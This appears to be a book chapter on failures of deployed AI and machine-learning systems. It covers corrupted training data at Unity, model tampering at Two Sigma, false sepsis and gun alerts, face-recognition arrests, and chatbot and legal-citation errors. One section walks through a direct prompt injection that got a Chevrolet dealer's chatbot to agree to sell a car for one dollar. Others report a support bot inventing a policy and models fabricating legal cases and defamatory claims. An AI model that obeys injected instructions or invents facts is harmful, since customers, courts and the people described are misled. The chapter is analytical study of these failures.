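Accuracy is worth so much in this business because each mistake, though it costs only a cent or two, is repeated across an enormous number of requests that no person looks at. Suppose an advertiser will pay $3 for each new player that an advertisement brings in. If the model estimates that one viewer in 100 will install the game, the tool can bid up to 3 cents to show the advertisement. If the true rate is one in 200, the tool pays up to 3 cents for a slot worth 1.5 cents. If the true rate is one in 50, it bids too little and loses a slot worth 6 cents to a competitor.

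In February and March 2022, Unity's revenue from this business slowed sharply. In Unity's *Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks* (2022), chief executive John Riccitiello gave two causes: a fault in its platform had made Audience Pinpointer less accurate, and Unity had lost the value of some of its training data, partly because it had taken in bad data from a large customer. He told investors that the company had built "more for growth and less for resiliency".

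Unity estimated the cost at about $110 million for 2022, with roughly 60% in the second quarter, 30% in the third and 10% in the fourth. The estimate includes nothing for the first quarter, although the trouble began in February, so the full cost was probably higher. But the estimate includes delays to new products, whose engineers Unity had moved to the repairs, as well as losses from bad bids.

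The recovery was slow because a model trained on bad data keeps what it learned from them even after the bad data stop arriving, whereas engineers can often fix a bug in an ordinary program by restoring an earlier version. Riccitiello said Unity would first rebuild the data, then retrain and improve the model, and that revenue would return only as customers increased their spending again.

The $110 million is Unity's forecast of its own shortfall. Riccitiello had an interest in presenting the problem as temporary and internal, since investors would have worried more about a lasting loss of customers or about Apple's new privacy rules, which had already disrupted mobile advertising. Unity (2022) reported total revenue of $297 million for the second quarter of 2022. That was only 9% more than a year earlier, whereas first-quarter revenue had grown 36%. The slowdown is consistent with his account,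 but total revenue doesn't show how much of it was due to the data rather than to other events that spring.

Unity did not name the customer or explain what was wrong with its data, and Riccitiello did not suggest that anyone had corrupted the data on purpose. But a competitor could have tried to harm Unity the same way, by deliberately adding false examples to the data its model trained on. Researchers call this *data poisoning*. A company that can't detect bad data supplied by accident is unlikely to detect data poisoning.

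### Two Sigma's trading models

According to US authorities, someone deliberately changed the models at Two Sigma, a firm that uses them to predict how securities will perform and trades on the predictions for its clients. A model's behaviour depends partly on its *parameters*, stored numbers that control, for example, how much weight it gives each input. Anyone who can change a live model's parameters can change what the firm buys and sells without changing the model's code.

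In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued an order against the investment firm Two Sigma. According to the order, staff had warned by March 2019 that many employees could freely write to a database holding parameters for some of the firm's trading models. ThinkAdvisor (2025) reports that the firm waited four years to deal with the problem. Between November 2021 and August 2023, one researcher altered 14 live models.

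The alterations concerned a *decorrelation* parameter. A firm with many models gains little from a new one that repeats what the others already predict, so it needs a way to strip out the overlap. In a simplified version, the new model's contribution is

$$\text{contribution} = \text{raw forecast} - d \times \text{the part other models already predict}$$

where *d* is the decorrelation parameter. Suppose the existing models predict that a share will rise by 2%, and the new model's raw forecast is 2.3%. With *d* at 1, the new model contributes only 0.3%, which is the information it adds. With *d* at 0, it contributes the whole 2.3%. If the firm adds its models' forecasts together, the total is now 4.3%, because it has counted the same 2% twice, and it buys far more of the share than it should.

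If the overlap between models is left in, a weak model resembles stronger ones and its record improves. According to Investment Executive's summary of the indictment, the altered models mimicked successful ones while appearing to earn distinct returns. Two Sigma's clients ended up with trades that differed in size, concentration and frequency from the strategies the firm had intended, according to the SEC's notice of its later suit against the researcher, *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025).

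Two Sigma had an approval process in which a researcher described a proposed change in a ticket and colleagues signed it off. But this process did not control what was entered in the database. Anyone with write access could enter a value that no ticket mentioned, and the live model would use it, so reviewers could not rely on the tickets to know what value the model was using.

Some clients lost $165 million as a result, which Two Sigma repaid. Other funds and accounts made over $400 million more than they otherwise would have. These gains don't cancel the harm, because they went to different clients and came from larger bets that nobody had agreed to. They do help explain how the changes could go unnoticed for so long, since anyone watching the firm's total returns would have seen an improvement. Two Sigma agreed to pay a $90 million penalty for leaving the vulnerability open and failing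 to supervise the researcher.

On 11 September 2025 the SEC sued the researcher, Jian Wu, for fraud, and federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced criminal charges. The SEC's suit named his employer, but the indictment did not (Bloomberg, *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says*, 2025). The authorities allege that he altered the models to raise his pay, and made further changes to hide this after the firm found out. Caixin Global (2025) reports that his year-end pay for 2022 was about $23 million, that he admitted in August 2023 to changing models without approval, and that Two Sigma then dismissed him. He was said to have returned to China, according to the same report. Prosecutors called him a fugitive when they announced the charges (Foley & Lardner, *Parallel SEC-Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away*, 2025).

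The charges remain allegations. In a December 2023 court filing, Wu denied responsibility for the losses and blamed them on the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions. He claimed that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. The SEC's order supports his claim about weak controls but does not settle whether he deceived his employer about what the models were doing, the central question in both cases against him.

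### Controls that would have caught each loss

Zillow needed to compare its forecasts with the resale prices of the houses it had bought. This would have revealed the selection effect, although only after the months it took to sell a house. A test on all houses in a city would have missed the effect because the errors cancel out there. Zillow was buying three homes for every one it sold, so its exposure grew much faster than its evidence of how accurate the forecasts were. A rule that tied new purchases to completed resales would have limited the loss, and a log of every overlay managers added would have shown whether the error came from the model or the overlays. These are ordinary checks on forecasts and spending. A security test would probably have found nothing wrong, because it looks for ways to attack a system.

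Unity needed to check incoming data before its model trained on them. Software can compare each customer's new data with its earlier data and hold back a batch that looks very different. It can also compare predicted installs with actual ones and raise an alarm when the gap widens. A saved copy of the last good model and its data shortens the recovery. Unity told investors in May 2022 that it was putting monitoring, alerting and recovery systems in place. An AI-specific security test could have helped even though there was no attacker, because feeding false records into a copy of the training system would have shown how the real one would handle a customer's bad data.

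At Two Sigma, the basic remedy would have been least privilege, under which a researcher could propose a new parameter value but only the approval system could write it to the database. A nightly comparison of the live values with the approved ones would have caught a change within a day. Testing whether forecasts that were supposed to be distinct had started to move together could also have worked, and the firm could easily have measured that correlation. An outside security tester with an ordinary employee's account would very likely have found the open database too, but Two Sigma's own staff had already reported it in March 2019, more than two and a half years before the first model was altered.

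## 2020 to 2026: alerts acted on as facts

Zillow's and Unity's software turned a model's estimates into offers and bids. Hospitals, schools and police forces more often use a model to alert a person, who then decides what to do. The model computes a score, such as a patient's risk of a dangerous infection, and the software sends an alert when the score passes a threshold. The alert does not show how rare the danger is, but how much the person should trust it depends partly on that rarity.

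### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic developed the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model was proprietary, and outside researchers worried that they could see little of how it worked.

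Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or nearly 7%. The model's *area under the curve* is the chance that it gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so random guessing would get 0.5. The model got 0.63, while Epic's own documents gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. MedCity News (2021) misread the 0.63 as the share of patients the model classified correctly.

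At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 33% of septic patients (its *sensitivity*) and correctly raised no alert for 83% of the others (its *specificity*). In 1,000 hospital stays with the same rate of sepsis, that works out as follows:

- 66 patients develop sepsis. The model flags 22 of them and misses 44.
- 934 patients do not. The model flags 159 of them anyway.

Staff therefore get alerts about 181 patients, and only 22 of those patients, or 12%, have sepsis. The general formula is

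$$\text{share of alerts that are right} = \frac{s \times p}{s \times p + f \times (1 - p)}$$

where *s* is the sensitivity, *f* is the share of healthy cases that the model wrongly flags, and *p* is the *base rate*, the share of all cases in which the danger is real. If sepsis were ten times rarer and the model performed just as well, only about 1.3% of its alerts would be right.

Staff also learned little from the absence of an alert, because about 95% of patients without one had no sepsis, compared with 93% of all patients. Andrew Wong, the study's first author, told MedCity News that the model had "minimal benefit above usual clinical practice".

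Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning hospitals are supposed to do before switching the model on. But the study's threshold was within the range Epic suggested, and moving it would only have traded false alerts for missed patients. The two sides also defined sepsis differently, which better explains the gap between their results. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong but calls its billing-code definition of sepsis imprecise. The model's first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by detecting the doctor's response to it.

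Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. It beat the first version at all four, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92. To compare the systems, the researchers set the threshold at each one to catch 60% of septic patients. The table converts some of the results into counts per 1,000 stays or emergency visits.

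| Model and place | Septic patients | Flagged | Missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | 66 | 22 | 44 | 159 |
| Version 2, Michigan, 2024–25 | 41 | 25 | 16 | 163 |
| Version 2, MetroHealth in Cleveland, 2023–24 | 18 | 11 | 7 | about 40 |

The two Michigan rows are only roughly comparable because they cover different mixes of patients. The newer row also excludes the 30% of Michigan's septic patients who became septic within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because the model cannot give a reliable score at that point. MetroHealth had the highest area under the curve of the four, 0.92, but about four in five of its alerts were false because so few of its patients had sepsis.

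These counts include each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. To catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts. Wong and colleagues suggest having a nurse screen flagged patients at the bedside and muting repeat alerts for some hours. Muting reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate.

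Neither study measured whether the alerts saved or harmed patients, so the evidence of actual harm is weaker than in the Tempe crash. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's public schools have a three-year, $2.6 million contract for Omnilert, software that searches images from the schools' cameras for guns. Omnilert's staff review suspicious images and forward any that seem plausible. Safety staff at the school district then either validate the alert, which brings in the police, or cancel it. Principals receive the messages only for their awareness, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

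On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, who was 16, was outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. The district's timeline of what followed is short:

- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert sent an alert.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** Two school safety officials and a member of the county police reviewed it and cancelled it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer. Because it was after school hours, he called the local precinct.
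- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him, and found the empty bag in his pocket.

The Baltimore Banner reports that Maryland's Inspector General for Education found the principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image on her phone, which could have made her overlook the cancellation text. She noticed it only after speaking to the police. She had told the school's officer that the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays an Ars Technica article on the findings. If so, her doubt had been lost by the time officers were responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon".

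Omnilert and the schools superintendent both said at first that the system had worked as designed. The superintendent told CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* that the system was meant to send an alert for people to check. That is a fair description of the software, and the people assigned to check the alert did so correctly within two minutes. But the district had sent the same alert to 15 people, ten of them in the police department, and cancelling it did not prevent them from acting on it. The Inspector General recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train staff twice a year. The district said it had trained principals before activating the system, but investigators could not confirm this because the district provided no attendance records.

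The students' legal complaint put the alert's confidence rating at 90%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. Someone could easily take that to mean a 90% chance of a gun, but fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts the district had received since 2023 required a call to the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* describes 99% of the alerts as false positives, which is a slightly stronger claim, since an alert can be accurate and still not require police.

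Even a very accurate detector would produce mostly false alerts in schools, because a real gun is so rarely in view of a school camera. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer says the county gets 12 false positives a day. The Inspector General counted 9,500 cameras. If the software checked one image a second from each, it would examine about 820 million images a day, and 12 errors would be one per 68 million images. Omnilert argues that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome, and its software did miss one in January 2025, before a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville. The danger of a miss is a reasonable argument for sending doubtful images to a trained reviewer, but a much weaker one for sending them to a principal and ten police employees at the same time.

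The Inspector General found no racial bias in the software, which had flagged Allen's hand because of its position and angle. Allen's grandfather disputes that finding and also questions whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which could not be determined by auditing the software.

On 17 November 2026, Allen and three friends sued the school board, Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers. They allege that police handcuffed all four of them, and had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns. Their lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation, but the Inspector General found that she had missed it. The students want damages and a ban on Omnilert in the county's schools until training and procedures improve. Omnilert has apologised to them and says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". No court has ruled on the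 claims.

### Arrests after face-recognition matches

Face-recognition software compares a face in one image with a database of photographs and returns the most similar ones. All of these matches can be wrong, because the person police want may not be in the database.

In 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. Michigan State Police ran a still from the shop's security video through facial recognition software, which returned an old driving-licence photo of Robert Williams. The report carried a warning in capital letters that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. A detective then showed six photos, including Williams's, to a security contractor for the shop. She had seen the theft only on the same video, but she picked Williams. In January 2020 police arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30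 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

Williams sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union. Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and agreed to new rules:

- Police may not arrest someone solely because of a face-recognition result, or because of a line-up that directly follows one.
- They may not put a person in a line-up on the strength of a face-recognition lead alone. They need independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime.
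- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department must audit its cases since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

Detroit's rules do not bind other cities. In February 2025 a woman in Manhattan told police that a delivery man about 5 feet 6 inches tall had exposed himself to her. In August The New York Times reported that police had run a grainy video image through face-recognition software, which produced six possible matches. One was Trevis Williams, who is 6 feet 2 inches tall and not connected to the Detroit case. The woman picked his photo from a line-up. Police arrested him in April and jailed him for more than two days, although his phone's location data put him about 12 miles away at the time of the offence. Prosecutors dropped the charge in July. Detroit's rules would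 have required other evidence against him before the line-up, and his height alone should have raised doubts.

A large database makes the base-rate problem worse. If police search 10 million photographs with software that wrongly matches one innocent person in a million, they should expect ten false matches. If the offender is in the database and the software finds him, a person picked at random from the matches has a one-in-eleven chance of being guilty. Police rarely publish how many searches lead to arrests or how many of those arrests are sound.

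### When a human check adds information

Each of these systems had a person between the alert and the action. How much that person could help depended on whether they had information the software lacked and the power to stop the action.

Odds make the value of extra information easy to see. Of the 1,000 Michigan patients, 66 had sepsis and 934 did not, or odds of about 1 to 14. An alert from the first version of the model roughly doubled the odds to 1 to 7, because it flagged septic patients about twice as often as others (33% against 17%). Suppose a nurse then examines each flagged patient and is ten times as likely to be worried if the patient has sepsis. If her judgement is independent of the model's errors, her concern multiplies the odds by ten, to 10 to 7, or about a 58% chance of sepsis.

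A line-up that follows a face-recognition search gives police much weaker evidence than an ordinary one. If the software has selected an innocent person, it did so because he resembles the offender, and a witness is likely to pick him for the same reason. The Detroit contractor's choice added even less, because the search image came from the same video she watched. If she was almost as likely to pick a lookalike as the thief, her choice barely raised the odds that the man she picked was the thief. Detectives still treated it as a second piece of evidence.

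At Kenwood, the reviewers had the right information and could cancel the alert in Omnilert's system, but they could not stop a telephone call. Fear of ignoring a real gun is a more likely reason for the principal's action than overtrust. Drivers develop overtrust in a car that usually steers well, but Omnilert's alerts hardly ever required the police. If the school's officer had been required to check the alert's status with the safety department before calling the precinct, he would have learned that it had been closed for more than ten minutes.

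## 2022 to 2026: answering for what a chatbot wrote

A nurse who receives a sepsis alert can check it by examining the patient, but a customer who asks a company's chatbot about the company's rules usually has no better source to check the answer against, and may spend money based on it. If the answer is wrong, someone has to decide whether the company must honor it.

### Air Canada's bereavement fares

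Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to the airline's bereavement page, which said that Air Canada did not accept claims after the trip.

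Moffatt bought a ticket for C$794.98 that day and a return ticket for C$845.38 five days later, then applied for the refund on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline and Moffatt could not agree on a refund.

The claim went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the tribunal treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, although Moffatt had not used the term. To succeed in such a claim, a claimant has to prove that each of five things is "more likely than not".

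| What Moffatt had to prove | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed a duty of care | It did, as a business selling a service to a consumer |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The reply contradicted the airline's own bereavement page |
| Air Canada was careless | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | A customer had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another |
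| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare |

The tribunal found Air Canada careless without examining how it had built or tested the chatbot, because the airline provided no information about either. Rivers based the finding on the chatbot's wrong answer and on the airline's failure to explain why customers should check one page against another. The decision therefore gives other companies little idea of how much testing would count as reasonable care.

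Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and held that a chatbot is just part of the company's website. The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's, though people often attribute the idea to the airline. The argument would have been weak even if Moffatt had spoken to a person, since companies are generally responsible for what their employees tell customers at work. Some legislatures, including California's, have since barred defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy.

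Rivers awarded C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare. Moffatt recalled an Air Canada agent saying that fare was about C$380 each way before taxes and charges, and the airline offered no other figure. In practice, the award gave Moffatt the price the chatbot had promised, which is closer to enforcing a contract than to undoing a false statement. The decision contains two small addition errors, both in the airline's favour. The two tickets cost C$1,640.36 together, not C$1,630.36, and the discounted outbound flight would have cost C$464.23, not C$474.23. Without these errors, the damages would have been C$670.88.

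### How far the Moffatt decision reaches

A small-claims tribunal's decision binds only the parties. Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email sent to other legal scholars five days later. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* predicted that a small claims court would probably not write the rules on AI and corporate liability. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, described the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

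Business summaries tend to overstate the ruling. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) claims that it "established" companies' liability for their AI systems' output, and presents the case as an example of *hallucination*, the common term for a fluent but false output from a language model. The decision supports neither claim. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and an employee may have typed an outdated rule into a scripted chatbot. Rivers's reasoning would still apply, but this possibility makes the case poor evidence about language models.

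Air Canada also defended itself badly, relying on the terms of its tariff without giving the tribunal a copy of the relevant part. A company that submitted its terms, or had put a clear warning beside the chat window, would have a better argument that the customer should have checked.

Later rulings that apply or reject Moffatt in a customer's case are hard to find. The closest is a Munich court's decision against Google in May 2026. The judges also refused to make readers verify a machine's answer, but the claimants were companies that the answer described, not customers who had relied on it.

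### The one-dollar Chevrolet

In December 2023 Chris Bakke, a technology executive, tried the ChatGPT-based chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California. He instructed it to agree with anything the customer said and to end every reply by calling it a legally binding offer. He then asked for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, which costs more than $50,000, and said his maximum budget was one dollar. The chatbot accepted and added that the offer was legally binding.

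This is the simplest form of prompt injection, in which the attacker types the instruction straight into the conversation. Bakke posted the exchange online, other people tried similar tricks, and the dealer took the chatbot down. The episode caused the dealer some embarrassment and demonstrated a vulnerability, but Bakke did not get a car.

If Bakke had sued for the car, he would very probably have lost. Common-law courts ask what a reasonable person in the buyer's position would have understood, and someone who has just ordered a chatbot to agree to everything cannot reasonably think the dealer means to sell. The low price would have been a lesser problem, because these courts rarely ask whether a price is fair. A human salesperson could not have bound the dealer to such a deal either, since any buyer would realise that no salesperson had the authority to make it.

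Courts also refuse to let buyers take advantage of an offer they know is a mistake. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*, six buyers ordered 1,606 laser printers from a Singapore website that had listed them at S$66 each instead of S$3,854. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2005 that there was no contract because the buyers had known about the error.

Software can still commit a company to a very bad bargain if the other side doesn't know anything is wrong. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the same court held a cryptocurrency exchange to trades its system had executed at about 250 times the market rate. The court considered what the programmer of the other party's trading software had known, and found that he had not known of any mistake.

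A car dealer should therefore worry more about a customer who asks an honest question and gets a plausible wrong price than about someone like Bakke. If a chatbot offers a $58,000 car for $52,000, the buyer may take it for an ordinary discount. The dealer could point to a notice saying that only a signed agreement is binding, but it could not easily argue that the customer must have known the price was wrong.

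### Cursor's device policy

In April 2025 a customer of Cursor, a start-up that sells an AI-assisted program for writing code, contacted support and was told by a bot named Sam that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. According to PYMNTS, the policy did not exist. Many programmers work on several computers, and the reply spread quickly on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with them. Some users said they were cancelling. Co-founder Michael Truell then wrote on Reddit that customers could use as many machines as they liked, and blamed an incorrect response from the support bot.

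Nobody is known to have sued over the reply, and few people would have had a good claim. Moffatt spent money because a false statement made a purchase look better than it was, whereas Sam's reply made the product look worse, and customers who cancelled saved the subscription fee. The loss therefore fell on Cursor, which has not said how much it lost. The kind of insurance that Lloyd's of London launched the following month covers claims in court, so it might not have paid for this loss.

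Cursor could have tested for this failure before launch by asking the bot questions that the company's policy documents did not answer and checking whether it passed those questions to a person. Such a test measures the bot's accuracy in ordinary use, with no attacker involved.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers are much better placed than airline passengers to check what a chatbot writes, and their professional rules require them to. *Mata v. Avianca* was the first widely known case of lawyers failing to do so. A passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research after the airline asked a federal court in New York to dismiss his injury claim. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, their brief cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the airline and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which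 ChatGPT had also produced. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

A legal citation has a regular form, with two parties, a volume, a series of law reports, a page and a year. A language model that has processed thousands of them can produce a new one that seems right without looking anything up. If a lawyer then asks the same model for the full opinion, it generates more text in the same style, so that text is not evidence that the case exists.

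Research tools made for lawyers try to prevent this by first searching a collection of real documents and adding the relevant passages to the prompt, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading products. Those rates include answers that cite a real case for something it does not support. The study tested older versions of the tools, but in April 2026 a federal appeals court was still dealing with errors by a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a research assistant sold by Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters.

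Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on AI-invented material. His database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data and tools. It grew by about five cases a day, though some of the growth may come from older cases found late and from judges paying closer attention.

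In Vaquill's breakdown, people without a lawyer account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The pattern is similar in Canada, where Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports 284 decisions by early November, and self-represented people were involved in 83% of those that the legal technology company Lexum examined. In England and Wales, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had invented, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

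These counts, like other incident counts, don't show how often errors occur. They are still better evidence than most news reports of AI failures, because each entry is based on a document in which a judge addressed the problem.

### What the courts did about it

Most penalties are small. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record an amount of money, with a median of $3,000. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) describes an October 2026 decision in which a federal judge in Brooklyn found that a lawyer had broken the rules by citing a fictitious case but imposed no sanction. The lawyer had withdrawn the citation once challenged.

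The largest amount in the American entries is $110,204, from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* in Oregon. Judge Mark Clarke called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume", according to ABA Journal. Most of the sum reimburses the other side's legal fees. The court also imposed a terminating sanction, which ends all or part of a party's case without a trial. One lawyer had deleted the fake cases from his briefs but left in the legal claims they were meant to support, and the judge considered this a cover-up. The plaintiffs appealed in July 2026, according to Vaquill.

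Large penalties have become more common because opposing lawyers now ask to be paid for the hours they spend exposing fake citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* describes an Illinois firm and one of its partners, who had to pay $59,500 to the firm that caught the fake citations. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, imposed a $30,000 fine in March 2026.

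Sometimes a lawyer's use of AI harms the client most. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, 14 of the 60 decisions cited in one of the defence lawyer's briefs did not exist. The judge ordered him to explain, and his response contained another false citation. She warned him that using AI did not excuse him from verifying his cases, but he then filed a brief citing another nonexistent one. In February 2026 she entered a default judgment against his client, who lost without a trial. In October she awarded a further $38,877.59 in fees and costs against the lawyer himself, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

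The same lawyer said he had put his brief through three rounds of AI review, but he had never checked the citations himself. A language model that rereads a brief without looking up the cases adds almost no new information, unlike a nurse who examines a flagged patient. A person can look up 60 citations in a legal database within hours.

The harshest professional penalties usually follow dishonesty as well as AI errors. In November 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had cited four hallucinated cases, made false statements to a judge about where they came from, and misrepresented real cases. WVXU's *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* (2026) adds that she owed more than $647,000 in judgments, including for incompetent representation, so the AI errors explain only part of the penalty.

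Judges have made the same mistake. The consequences are more serious because a court order takes effect without anyone else's agreement, while a lawyer's brief still has to persuade a judge. A law clerk for a federal judge in Mississippi used a generative AI tool on an order that temporarily blocked a state law on teaching about diversity. The order cited a nonexistent decision, misquoted the law and attributed statements to people who did not exist. The judge called the errors clerical. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for the region, cancelled a later injunction and assigned the case to another judge, as Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports.

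### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

No opposing lawyer checks a consultant's report for mistakes. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the rules and software that automatically penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. After the department published the report in mid-2025, Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist, including a book attributed to a colleague. The report also contained an invented quotation attributed to a federal court judgment.

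In October 2025 the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Deloitte agreed to give up the last instalment of its fee. It did not publicly confirm that the model had caused the errors, although invented references like these are typical of language models.

The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed, and it continued to use them. Rudge thought the recommendations could not be trusted because the method behind them was flawed and undisclosed. The department's position is reasonable for findings based on Deloitte's examination of the computer system, which do not depend on academic references, but it is harder to defend for the legal parts. The misquoted judgment concerned an earlier automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, which the government had admitted was unlawful, so an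 accurate account of it mattered to a review of another automated penalty system. There is no public evidence that the errors changed any jobseeker's payments.

### False statements about people who never asked

In late 2024 customers began to cancel contracts with Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota. Some said they had seen on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. Wolf River sued Google for defamation in March 2025, alleging that Google's AI systems had generated the claim, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The case was still undecided in late 2025, and as far as is publicly known, no court has since ruled on whether Google defamed the company.

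Wolf River could not have used Moffatt's argument, because a claim for negligent misrepresentation belongs to the person who believed the false statement. Wolf River had not relied on Google's text, and its customers, who had, may have lost nothing. Defamation law instead lets the person the statement was about sue for the harm caused by others believing it.

The two claims also treat carelessness differently. In the US, a private person or company must usually show at least that the publisher was negligent. A public figure must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. These standards are hard to apply when no human wrote or read the text before publication. In the Georgia case *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The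 journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, soon established that the claim was false and never published it. The host had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss. Wolf River's allegations are stronger on loss, because it says that customers believed the text and left.

Plaintiffs in these cases generally stress that the software composed the accusation itself. This matters because US law largely protects websites from liability for what other people write. Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again* (2026) describes a Utah man who says that Google's AI falsely linked him to sex crimes and that the allegations appeared nowhere else.

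A company can less easily claim ignorance of a false AI output once someone has complained about it. James Keene helped the FBI investigate a suspected serial killer in prison. He alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The software may have confused him with the suspect. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois allowed part of his defamation suit to continue. His amended complaint says that false statements kept appearing until at least late that month, long after he had told Google about them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene v. Google* (2026). In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google for at least $1.5 million. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued Over False AI Overview About Musician* reports his claim that a First Nation cancelled his concert after an AI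 Overview called him a convicted sex offender. No court has tested either man's allegations at trial.

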